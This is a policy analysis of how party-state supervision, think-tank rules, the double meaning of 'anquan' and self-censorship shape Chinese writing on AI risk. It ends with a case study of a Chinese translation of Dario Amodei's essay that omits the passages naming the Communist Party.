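# Political constraints on Chinese AI safety analysis and how to read it

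## Who writes about AI risk in China, and for whom

Chinese universities, state laboratories and think tanks publish a growing body of work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Their authors work under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. Foreign governments, AI companies and researchers read this work mainly to learn whether China shares their worry about frontier AI risk, the risk that people will misuse the most capable models or lose control of them, causing large-scale harm. Readers can rarely tell from the texts alone, because Party supervision limits what an author can publish and some authors write with foreign readers in mind.

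Two statements from 2026 show the difficulty. On 4 July the AI scientist Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that the risk of AI replacing humanity and driving it extinct is always present, because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. The Shanghai news site Guancha reported the remark to Chinese readers in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Ten weeks later Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence service as Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party's internet regulator. He wrote that adversaries who abuse AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", by which he meant the party's hold on power. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten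 political stability* (2026) opens with this passage.

Zeng directs an institute whose Chinese name contains the phrase 人工智能安全, which appears as "AI Safety" in its English name. The title of Chen's essay contains the same six characters.

Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, so he and Chen are not simply a candid scientist and a censor. He had also said nearly the same thing to the UN Security Council three years before the Beijing speech. His own text of the UN speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), adds the longer-term reason that humanity has given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect it. The repetition could reflect a settled conviction, as the specific argument suggests. It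 could also mean that officials have heard the line many times and see no harm in it. The Beijing speech establishes only that a scientist in good standing can talk about human extinction on a public stage in the capital, and that a Chinese news site can print it.

Chen's essay is about more than censorship, though it doesn't prove that China's security chief has joined the AI safety cause. Chen also warned that AI makes it faster and cheaper to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, a standard item on foreign lists of frontier risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wants a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and quicker progress on laws covering AI research and development. These measures may be put in place even if he wants them mostly for the sake of regime stability.

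### One word for safety and security

Much of the confusion comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It can describe a machine that will not injure its user or a state that its enemies cannot overthrow.

The opening of Chen's essay, as printed in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), includes the clause 加快构建人工智能安全风险防治体系. The translator David Cowhig gives this as "accelerate the establishment of a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks" in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). *Anquan* (安全) can mean "security" or "safety", so "AI safety risks" would be just as faithful to the dictionary, but the clause could then come from a safety institute's work plan. Only the context shows which meaning is intended. Just before this clause, Chen calls on officials to carry out the "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine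 that Xi Jinping proposed in 2014 and that Chen had explained at length in an earlier essay, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*. The *anquan* in that doctrine can only mean security, so Cowhig's choice looks right.

Other texts use *anquan* for both security and safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) calls on states to hold to a shared view of *anquan*, which is diplomats' language for security between countries. A few lines later it calls on them to improve the *anquan* of AI technology along with its reliability and controllability, which is an engineer's idea of safety. The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, uses the same Chinese word throughout, but its English version mostly has "AI safety" and switches to "AI security" when proposing international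 research networks. Counts of "safety" in English versions of Chinese documents therefore partly reflect translators' habits.

The ambiguity also affects claims about regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments of their services. The statement "China requires safety assessments of AI" is therefore true, but most English readers will misread it because, as Singer and colleagues explain, the assessments are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output.

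### Three kinds of think tank

China has more than 1,900 active think tanks. *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec 2024), a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, sorts them by how closely they are tied to the party-state.

- **Official** think tanks are units inside party or government organs. Party secretaries with civil-service rank lead them.
- **Semi-official** think tanks belong to universities, industry associations or other public institutions. They have more say over their own research, under the eye of the parent body. At Renmin University in Beijing, for instance, the party committee probably interferes little with the daily work of the university's Chongyang Institute, but it can veto activities and start disciplinary proceedings.
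- **Civil** think tanks have no public parent and register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs as civil organisations. They raise their own money.

Official bodies have the most direct effect on policy but work in the most controlled research environment. Civil bodies have the least effect, often lack access to data, and are only a little more independent. Grünberg and Stec judge that there is now almost no room for truly independent think tanks, since even private ones work under political supervision.

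Official think tanks also face different controls on what they publish and what their staff say to each other. Staff may discuss issues critically and fairly openly in private, for an audience of officials. If so, the most influential think tanks' publications are a poor guide to the advice they give.

### The main writers on AI risk

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is at the official end of the range. According to the *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a reading guide by China specialists, CAICT has evaluated the trustworthiness of AI systems since about 2019 and large language models since 2023. Its likely readers are the ministry and the companies that the ministry regulates. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Kai Chen, Ding Li and colleagues,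 2026) cites a typical example, a 2026 guide to the security of AI agents that CAICT wrote with Tencent Cloud. The guide gives practical advice, in Chinese, to domestic industry.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) also belong here. Foreign specialists have long described CICIR as the research arm of the Ministry of State Security, Chen's ministry, a tie that is very probable but not documented. Its staff write for the leadership and also talk to foreigners. CICIR was among the Chinese institutes that resumed visits to Brussels after the pandemic.

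Two laboratories fit the scale less neatly, because they build and test AI as well as write about it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory both depend on state backing, which puts them nearest the semi-official kind. They answer to their state sponsors and write mostly for other researchers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent scientists, credits Shanghai AI Laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. BAAI matters more as a meeting place. At its June 2024 conference, several Chinese panellists supported a Chinese AI safety institute, eight months before CnAISDA appeared.

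Tsinghua University in Beijing has two semi-official policy centres that foreigners often meet. Both answer to the university, whose president, as is usual in China, is a party official. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet), leads the Institute for AI International Governance, which advises on domestic rules and holds international conferences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held dialogues with American think tanks. She also writes for foreigners in English in the *South China Morning Post*.

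Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, is closest to the civil end. No ministry or university oversees it, though it is subject to the same general supervision as any private body in China. It convenes safety discussions inside the country, but much of its best-known writing is in English for readers abroad: the report series *State of AI Safety in China* and a newsletter. Wagner and colleagues recommend Concordia's work under most of their headings on Chinese AI governance. Foreigners who don't read Chinese will therefore learn about the field largely through Concordia, which has the least formal power of the organisations listed here.

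These labels describe institutions, and people move between them. Xue is a university professor with access to the cabinet. Zeng's institute works roughly as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, and he has also held a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and briefed the UN. A reader can learn more from someone's rank, past offices and advisory seats than from the name of their institution.

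### Three channels

Chinese experts put their views on AI risk into three kinds of text. One is the internal report (*neican*), which goes to officials and is never published. A leader who finds a report useful may write a comment (*pishi*) on it to endorse it, give an instruction or ask for more work. For example, the Tsinghua economist Hu Angang has explained major UN and World Bank reports to the top leadership, and Li Keqiang, then premier, is said to have marked some of his work with approval. The China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, circulates much of its research only in internal reports.

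Chinese-language publications reach officials, companies, students and the general public, and can be surprisingly blunt. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu argues that China should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl" with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant systems. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains the party's senior officials. The article is therefore weak evidence of the school's own position, but it does show that one of its students could publish such a warning without euphemism. Companies also contribute to Chinese-language work on AI governance. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba jointly drafted *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, on global AI governance, and issued it in Chinese for comment.

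English-language publications are written for foreigners and are often openly promotional. Yao Xu of Fudan University wrote *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025) for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, and the university introduced the article to Chinese readers as presenting China's contribution to global AI governance. Even official translations need checking, since Wagner and colleagues warn that English versions of government documents sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways.

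Outsiders normally see only the second and third channels, so a subject missing from them may still be covered extensively in the internal reports. But the internal reports may simply be about chips and growth, so outsiders can't assume that they express more alarm than the published papers.

The language of a text helps test the suspicion that Chinese warnings about AI are staged for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese sources, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so it is unlikely that they were meant to deceive the West. The scientists may still have domestic motives. One of the three, Zhang Bo, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security technology.

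### Four questions that readers merge

"Is China worried about AI?" contains at least four questions, and evidence on one of them can be nearly worthless for the next.

**Does the author believe it?** At a Shanghai conference in 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said of humanity that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, think that experts in his circle are genuinely concerned. Chinese intellectuals can also speak fairly freely where the leadership has not yet settled on a position. Where it has, dissent is harder to interpret. Grünberg and Stec, writing about Chinese scholars who criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine, say that such a person may be speaking from courage, may be tolerated because the dissent is useful to Beijing, or may be playing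 a part that officials assigned.

It helps to check whether an institution backs its leader's stated concern about AI risk with research. Huang Tiejun of BAAI signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same pace as capability, and his laboratory supports one of the country's largest safety research groups. The two men sound about equally worried in their public statements, but only Zhou's institution has spent heavily on safety work.

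Xi's public letter to Yao in 2024 praised his scientific work, and is weak evidence that Xi agrees with him about extinction. The official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025 is better evidence that the leadership is concerned about AI risk. In it, the party's top leaders warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of technical monitoring and emergency response. Even so, Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

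**Will policy follow?** Leaders can share the scientists' fears and still put growth first, and in mid-2025 promoting AI to revive the economy was clearly the more urgent aim. Policy can also come about for reasons that have little to do with the scientists' warnings. Chen presented his proposals as a way to carry out Xi's instructions and published them in the magazine of a regulator with power over AI companies. Whether the supervision platform gets built depends little on his private beliefs about AI. There is fair evidence that Zeng means what he says about extinction, but very little in his speech suggests that any ministry will act on it.

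## How the party-state directs what think tanks study and publish

Chinese leaders want think tanks to provide advice good enough to govern a complicated economy without publicly challenging the party, but these goals are hard to reconcile. Since 2015, leaders have written rules meant to achieve both. Researchers can be fairly frank in reports to officials, but the party-state controls what they publish much more tightly.

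The main document is the Opinions on "new types of think tanks", which the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued on 20 January 2015. *2015中国智库年度发展报告* (Guangming Daily, 2016) called it the first programmatic document on think tanks in the history of the People's Republic. According to *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era and Implications for Indian Engagement* (Jargad, 2025), an "opinion" at this level does not bind like a law, but ministries and local governments use it as the blueprint for their own detailed rules.

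*Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics* (2015), available in English from DigiChina, gives four guiding principles. Think tanks must accept party leadership, which the drafters spelled out as "Party management of think tanks". They must work on the tasks that the leadership considers most important. They should show a scientific spirit and "bold exploration", with discussion on equal terms between people who disagree about policy. They should also develop in an orderly way, which Grünberg and Stec take to mean without causing social disruption. The call for boldness is probably sincere, since leaders who want useful advice need people willing to disagree with them. But it ranks below party leadership and service to the party's priorities, as researchers who have to choose between them will know.

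### Registration, sponsors and the party branch

Civil think tanks have no parent body, so they have to find a supervisor elsewhere. In May 2017 nine party and government departments issued rules for them, using the term "social think tanks". China Development Brief's *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks* lists the Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security among the nine.

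Newspapers described the rules very differently. Chen Mengwei (2017), in *Social think tanks earn recognition*, reported in *China Daily* that the government was at last giving these think tanks strong support, and that their foreign staff might get public health insurance. Zhuang Pinghui of the *South China Morning Post* reported that think tanks had been ordered to serve the Communist Party and to register "big events" and overseas donations, on penalty of closure. Both accounts are accurate, because the government offered support and imposed supervision in the same document.

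Under the system of "dual responsibility", which Grünberg and Stec date to 2017, a civil think tank must register with the civil affairs authorities and have an official sponsor, either the local federation of social sciences or a government department that deals with the think tank's subject. The system seems to be older in substance. *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks and the Internationalization of the State* (Hayward, 2018) mentions a 2005 law that already required civil think tanks to register and find an official affiliate, which many failed to do. A think tank that loses its sponsor can also lose its registration, so a sponsor probably seldom needs to forbid anything outright.

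Local rules show more clearly what a sponsor does. In December 2018 the Chongqing Civil Affairs Bureau and eight other city departments implemented the national policy with *关于促进社会智库健康发展的实施意见*. The sponsor vets a think tank before it registers and afterwards oversees its political education, finances, staffing, seminars and foreign contacts. The think tank must report large conferences, major publicity campaigns and donations, and it needs approval to start a journal, website or social media account. If its survey results overlap with official statistics, the sponsor should consult the statistics department about releasing the results.

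The party also works inside the organisation. The Chongqing bureau wants a party branch in every civil think tank that can support one, and a visiting instructor or liaison officer in those that can't yet. The branch gives its opinion on important decisions, major spending, large donations and foreign activities. Branch leaders are supposed to hold management posts in the think tank, and managers are supposed to hold posts in the branch. These rules cover only one city, and enforcement may well be patchy. Even so, a researcher there with an unwelcome paper on AI would have to worry about how several people inside the think tank might react before any censor saw it.

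Five economics professors founded the Unirule Institute of Economics in 1993 to promote market reforms, and it became one of China's most respected think tanks. In 2019 the civil affairs authorities banned it as "unregistered and unauthorised", as Jargad recounts. The stated offence was administrative, so the authorities didn't have to name an objectionable article. Other think tanks learned that the state would close a prominent liberal institute, but not which of its opinions had led to the ban.

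Hayward, writing before the ban about earlier pressure on Unirule, accepts that the pressure was censorship but thinks foreign reports missed part of the story. She cites a Chinese critic who says Unirule took more than two million yuan from overseas sources in 2008. Unirule also had close ties to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that argued for privatising China's rural land. Some Chinese scholars were sincerely worried about the influence of such money. Their worry explains why Unirule had opponents outside the propaganda system, but not why the authorities closed it when they did.

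No new national rules on think tanks from 2025 or 2026 have come to light. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law lists dual registration and party supervision among the current barriers to forming a social organisation in China, and Jargad treats the 2015 Opinions as the current framework. This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because party bodies don't publish all their instructions. In January 2015 the party also issued a document tightening political discipline in universities, which house most Chinese think tanks. The party announced the document without releasing its text, according to DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work in Higher Education* (2015).

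### Topics and money

Think tanks often receive topics and funding together. The 2015 Opinions tell central party and state bodies to guide think tanks through tenders, government purchasing, direct commissions and joint projects. Hayward, who worked for three years as a researcher at a leading Beijing think tank, describes a list of more than a hundred "commissioned topics" (*weituo keti*) that officials compile from government bureaus' requests. Think tanks choose from the list and can also do their own research.

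This leaves more freedom than outsiders might expect. A researcher can study how people could lose control of AI even if the topic isn't on the list, as long as someone pays for the work. Jargad found that most think tanks depend on government funds or private backers, and that even the privately backed ones look for government project grants. The party-state can therefore do much of its steering by making some subjects easier to fund than others.

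The party-state pays closer attention to a small group of institutions. The 2015 Opinions set out plans for 50 to 100 "national high-end think tanks". The party's central reform group approved a pilot scheme on 9 November 2015, and a first list of 25 followed in December. By 2021 there were 29, including nine that answered directly to the Central Committee, the State Council or the Central Military Commission. Another 17 belonged to universities and research institutions, and one to a state-owned company.

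Jargad classes the remaining two as non-governmental, but Grünberg and Stec count all 29 as official bodies, public universities or their institutes. The China Center for International Economic Exchanges, which was on the first list, may explain the disagreement. It is registered as a civil organisation and is funded mostly by membership fees and donations, but a former vice premier founded it and the state planning agency guides its work.

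The leadership put the party's Propaganda Department, also called the Publicity Department in English, in charge of the pilot scheme rather than the Central Policy Research Office. Jargad takes this as a sign of how much leaders care about a unified public message. The department polices public speech, but according to Hayward it also passes uncensored reports from the high-end think tanks, including unpublished criticism, directly to the top leaders.

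### Frank in private

Those reports are part of a wider system of internal reports, or *neican*, which circulate in several series, each for readers of a particular rank. Jargad lists one for Politburo members and the central party and government offices, others for ministers and provincial chiefs, another for prefecture-level officials, and a weekly selection that goes down to county leaders. An author can reach some of the country's most powerful people with a text that most colleagues will never see.

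An author hopes for a *pishi*, a leader's written comment, in return. If the leader uses it to request more research, money can come with the request, so one successful report may lead to another commission. Grünberg and Stec say that *pishi* have become a way of assessing think tanks and universities, which therefore compete for leaders' attention. A successful submission can have a modest aim. The Center for China and Globalization, a civil think tank in Beijing, proposed calling China's Belt and Road scheme an "initiative" in English instead of a "strategy", and Jargad reports that the responsible leader approved the change in 2017.

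Confidentiality makes criticism safer. Several think-tank scholars told Hayward that they could speak freely to officials because the exchanges were private, and one said that leaders had urged think tanks to be forthright for the good of the party. A prominent scholar said he had begged top leaders to rein in corruption in the Politburo, and later events suggest that they listened. If he had said it openly, they would have treated it as a personal attack. These scholars were describing their own courage and influence, which makes their accounts somewhat less reliable. But it is believable that officials would tolerate more criticism in private, where a warning can help them fix a problem without embarrassing them.

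The Chongqing bureau says that academic research has no forbidden zones, but publicity has discipline (学术研究无禁区，宣传有纪律). The 2015 Opinions require think tanks to get permission before publishing findings on topics that party committees or governments have entrusted to them, and on topics that involve national security or scientific and technological secrets. A study of dangerous capabilities in a leading Chinese model could easily fall into more than one of these categories. The published literature on AI risk may therefore be thinnest on the questions that most interest the government.

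Chinese scholars disagree about whether the internal reports are as frank as this suggests. Several of them appear in *A Hundred Think Tanks Bloom in China*, a 2016 collection that François Godement introduced for the European Council on Foreign Relations. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University complained that too many think tanks work only to win *pishi* and explain policy, instead of giving leaders a range of options. Zhao Minghao, of a party research centre, advised think tanks to study leaders' speeches, find out what was troubling the leaders and choose research topics accordingly. Zhao's advice is sensible for researchers' careers, but it would probably produce more of the work Zhu complained about.

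By contrast, the economist Nie Huihua said that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had criticised major policies, including the Belt and Road, without holding back. He also credited the academy with new ideas for carrying out those policies. Nie and Zhu could both be right, because a researcher can be blunt about how officials are pursuing a goal without questioning the goal. An internal report on AI seems more likely to call the country's safety testing inadequate than to call the pursuit of AI leadership a mistake, though nobody outside the system can check.

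Public criticism has sometimes been possible too. Under Hu Jintao, Ge Yanfeng of the State Council's own research centre publicly called the national health reform unsuccessful, and he continued to take part in Politburo study sessions. Jargad cites this case as evidence that experts with official posts do sometimes criticise policy. However, she was told in Beijing that think-tank researchers under Xi often express their criticism in the party's current or past official wording.

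### What this does to writing on AI

*Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024) discusses four Chinese texts on AI that give some idea of the results. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington had them translated. One is a white paper on AI-generated content by CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. Another contains remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The third is an official account of a State Council meeting on reviving the countryside. The fourth is a journal article on ChatGPT and national security by Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a master's student.

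Creemers thinks these papers follow a pattern that is very common when experts close to the state write about new technology. The experts describe what the technology can do, weigh its likely benefits and risks, and then recommend how the authorities can guide its further spread in line with existing policy. CAICT's paper, for example, covers uses of AI in media, shopping, manufacturing and health care before turning to the dangers, chiefly harmful content and weak network security. It also refers to guidance on algorithms that the CAC, the internet regulator, issued in 2021.

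Huang and Yao are much gloomier. According to Arcesati and Creemers, the two fear that ChatGPT will let foreigners manipulate Chinese public opinion, expose government data, make crime easier and put many people out of work. They also think that American control of the best models will divide the world into AI haves and have-nots. Yet they respond by calling for more AI, with China forming regional organisations, sharing training data and technology with other countries, and helping those countries build infrastructure. Most of these risks come from foreign powers and criminals, and Creemers's summary doesn't include machines escaping human control.

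Policy papers in most countries move from features to risks to recommendations, so that structure alone is weak evidence of party direction. The ending is more distinctive, because the writer takes the government's goals as given and argues only about how to reach them. But this pattern is drawn from only four texts, which CSIS chose, and two of them come from the government itself.

The underlying argument appears more bluntly as a slogan in the Chinese debate: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全). The slogan's origin is unclear, and it may never have become official wording, so an author who repeats it isn't necessarily following an instruction. But the reasoning is familiar from official policy. Creemers writes that the four texts present a view in which China must catch up in advanced technology to protect its autonomy and national security, or face Western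 hegemony again. If that view is right, falling behind is itself a security risk, which officials must weigh against the risks of the technology.

The slogan is also more persuasive because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An engineer who says a model is not yet *anquan* means it might do harm. A planner can reply that China would not be *anquan* without such models, meaning that its rivals could dominate it. In English these would sound like different subjects, but in Chinese the planner seems to be answering the engineer's concern.

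An author who accepts the slogan can still present testing, incident reporting, emergency plans and limits on particular uses as ways to keep development on track. Weng Chunlu's proposals for avoiding an AI "Chernobyl" are an example. Recommending that China stop training larger models for a time is far harder, because under the slogan a halt in development is the greatest insecurity. The author would have to show that a halt makes the state safer, and probably that China's rivals would halt as well. A Chinese policy paper's failure to call for a pause is therefore poor evidence that its author opposes one.

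The authorities don't always put development first, though. Creemers concludes that their priority is managing risk, particularly risk to the regime, and that they expect companies to bear much of the cost. Chinese AI companies already follow burdensome rules meant to stop chatbots from giving politically unwelcome answers. The leadership is evidently willing to make AI development more expensive when it takes a danger seriously enough.

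### Where experts change the rules

The best evidence that experts can influence policy comes from AI regulation. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the terms and requirements in finished rules back to the people who proposed them. It describes the process as a funnel with four layers. In the first, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. In the second, Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. In the third, scholars, companies and journalists argue about solutions, and in the fourth, party and state agencies turn some of these into rules. Proposals often go back and forth between the layers.

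The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's fear of losing control over the news people see. While officials were working on them, academics and journalists documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions, and the final rules included protections for workers. Companies also had influence, as when regulators writing the rules on synthetic media adopted "deep synthesis", a bland term Tencent had promoted to replace the politically toxic "deepfakes".

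Public debate may also have softened the 2023 rules on generative AI. The draft required both training data and chatbot answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. The draft prompted debate over how to keep content controls without holding back a young industry, and Sheehan notes that the version the government issued that summer was "significantly less restrictive".

Some experts help draft regulations. The CAC often brings in scholars from think tanks under other ministries, and CAICT's staff have worked closely with it on AI governance. A CAICT paper on a regulatory problem may therefore come from people who are helping to write the regulation. Such a paper is unlikely to contain dissent, but it can be a good guide to the next rule.

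Sheehan judges that public debate on AI governance was unusually lively and open in 2023. He suggests this was because the questions were technical and new, and ministries and state companies had not yet built up interests to defend. Xi had said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but he seems to have left the details to others. By contrast, almost nothing about Taiwan is open to public debate. Few of the experts Sheehan discusses would contradict the party's ideology, and none could get a proposal considered if it went against Xi's expressed wishes.

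It is uncertain how far his findings extend to frontier AI risk. His main cases concern online content, working conditions and the burden on companies, and he published in July 2023, nearly two years before the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The party's top leaders have now warned of unprecedented risks themselves, so experts can probably give similar warnings more safely. But the leaders are also counting on AI for growth, which may have made it harder to argue against building it quickly.

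### Is independence the right test?

Hayward objects to judging Chinese think tanks by their distance from the government. She thinks people who do this idealise Western think tanks, which also have to please donors, politicians and the media. RAND, the American defence think tank, for example, became a non-profit corporation to disguise its close connections with the Air Force. She thinks they also oversimplify China by assuming that a single authority hands down decisions. Chinese ministries and regions bargain with each other, and a think tank with official ties can take part.

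She would rather ask whose interests a think tank serves. Some Chinese scholars want more private donations, so that researchers depend less on the state. Others fear that companies and foreign funders would buy influence. They want think tanks to stay inside the state, spread across many agencies and regions so that no single interest dominates. Hu Angang, the Tsinghua economist, has proposed a definition of independence that a state-funded institute could meet. The institute would have to choose its own topics, do its own research and be able to publish independently.

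Hayward is right about influence. CAICT is part of the state and helps shape regulation, while Unirule had far more distance from the government and no longer exists. A foreign reader who ignores think tanks with ministry ties will miss much of the best evidence about where policy is going. But a think tank's influence doesn't show whether its authors were free to publish what they thought. They need permission to publish on commissioned topics, so that work doesn't meet the last part of Hu's own definition.

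Hayward doubts that companies will fund think tanks whose research goes against their interests. This concern applies to AI research because companies that build the models, including Tencent and Alibaba, also help write about the risks. A private institute funded by such companies might have less to fear from a ministry than CAICT does, but might have just as little reason to propose that China build AI more slowly.

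## Self-censorship: how it is detected and what it removes

Party branches and publication permits explain only part of what is missing from Chinese writing on AI. Authors and editors also cut passages that nobody has told them to cut, because they expect trouble otherwise. Outsiders find this self-censorship hard to detect because a paper whose author deleted a paragraph about police surveillance looks much like one whose author never thought of writing it.

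An official order can leave the same gap in an author's work as self-censorship. Scholars at Risk's *Obstacles to Excellence*, a report on pressure on Chinese universities, separately lists orders that ban particular topics and surveillance that leads academics to censor themselves. The author may also find the subject dull and would have left it out in any country.

Orders, self-censorship and lack of interest tend to leave different traces. An order should produce the same omission in many texts at about the same time. Self-censorship should vary more between authors, because some are bolder or have less to lose. It also leaves euphemisms, and an author who replaces a sensitive name with a vague phrase must have had the name in mind. If authors are merely uninterested, they should omit harmless material about as often as sensitive material of similar importance.

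### Why vague limits make people careful

A vague limit makes a writer cut more than a clear one would, because she has to guess where it is, and a wrong guess hurts her far more than leaving out a sentence. Suppose she thinks a remark about police use of AI has a one-in-fifty chance of losing her a promotion. The remark adds little to a long paper, so she cuts it, even though she thinks it is almost certainly allowed. Her editor and her institute's party branch may then cut more for the same reason.

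Authors who post online also have to guess what software will flag. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for human moderators alone, so WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to AI tools for censorship (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Punishments can be as hard to predict as the rules. Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank that reports to the cabinet. According to Freedom House's *Beijing's economic censorship*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, he disappeared in April 2024, apparently into detention, after he disparaged the economy in a private WeChat group. Some reports say he had "improperly discussed central policies" and alluded to Xi Jinping's mortality, but his exact words are unclear. As with the ban on Unirule, colleagues could only guess what the punishment was for.

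The academy was running a discipline campaign at about the same time. investingLive's *China top government economic adviser disappears after criticism of Xi Jinping* (2024) says that party members in leadership posts had to sign pledges, and that the academy reminded them of "10 prohibitions", which include publishing improper material, a vague term that gives authors little guidance. The economist Nie Huihua praised this same academy for criticising major policies without holding back. Zhu's case doesn't refute him, since Zhu made his remarks in a chat group and not in an internal report. But it suggests that confidentiality protects criticism addressed to officials, not private talk in general.

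Public critics have also been punished severely. East China University of Political Science and Law dismissed the legal scholar Zhang Xuezhong in 2013 over his comments on the constitution. In May 2020 he posted an open letter on WeChat criticising the national legislature and the system of government, and the authorities reportedly detained him the next day (Scholars at Risk, 2020). According to Jargad, the authorities have kept Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua professor and critic of Xi, under close surveillance and out of contact since 2020.

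None of these cases concerned AI. The three men had criticised the leadership, the political system or economic policy. A researcher who writes about AI escaping human control probably has much less to fear, but might still hesitate to write about how the police use AI.

### Sixty-one articles about four essays

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026), published in May in the online publication AI Frontiers. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed 61 mainland Chinese media sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and forum threads, during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. These sources show directly what editors and bloggers thought safe to print, but they show only indirectly what a researcher at a state institute would risk, because they include no think-tank papers.

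Each source discusses one of four Western essays that expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* calls for a huge American project to keep the United States ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, covers a wider set of dangers, from biological weapons to unemployment.

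*Superintelligence Strategy* had only six Chinese sources, *Situational Awareness* had 13, and the other two essays had more than 20 each. Most sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six drew more. Duff thinks total readership probably passed one million for each of the two most popular essays and reached the hundreds of thousands for each of the others. People in mainland China could read all four originals without special software.

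He classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. He also describes the coverage as sympathetic, and some of it was. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China. But the 85% figure shows only that most writers didn't argue with the essays, not that they agreed, and some may have stayed neutral out of caution.

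Duff considers competition between the United States and China a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, or roughly 12 or 13 articles and four articles, out of a little over 20 for each. About half the articles on the other two essays must therefore have mentioned competition, so the share was unusually low only for Amodei's essay.

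Fear could explain the lower figure for Amodei, who directly accuses the party, while *AI 2027* tells a story about a fictional Chinese company. But China may also be easier to leave out of a summary of Amodei. A blogger could summarise his views on jobs and bioweapons without mentioning China, whereas the race is the plot of *AI 2027*, and leaving it out takes some effort. Both explanations predict a lower figure for Amodei, so the contrast isn't evidence for one over the other.

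The sample also could include only articles that were still online when Duff looked. If moderators had already deleted bolder ones, the surviving articles would make Chinese writers look more cautious than they were.

### A translation with the party removed

A nearly complete Chinese translation of Amodei's essay gives much better evidence than the percentages. The financial news site Wallstreetcn, which Duff calls Wall Street News, published it on 29 January 2026 under a headline that translates as *Human civilization faces the most severe test!*. Saving space could explain an omission from a summary, but not why a translation that keeps almost 19,000 words would drop 200.

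The missing paragraph comes from a list of those who might use AI to seize power. Amodei ranks them "in order of severity" and puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a surveillance state. Democracies come second. Wallstreetcn's translation cut the entry on the party but still said the list was in order of severity. A Chinese reader would therefore conclude that Amodei considers democracies the most serious threat on the list.

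Duff says that everything else in the essay remained intact. A comparison of the original with the English version of the Wallstreetcn article on Longport, an investment platform, turns up several more cuts in the same part of the essay:

- The original describes four tools of autocracy, and the entry on AI surveillance is gone.
- The entry on AI propaganda survives, without its remarks about TikTok as a channel for party propaganda.
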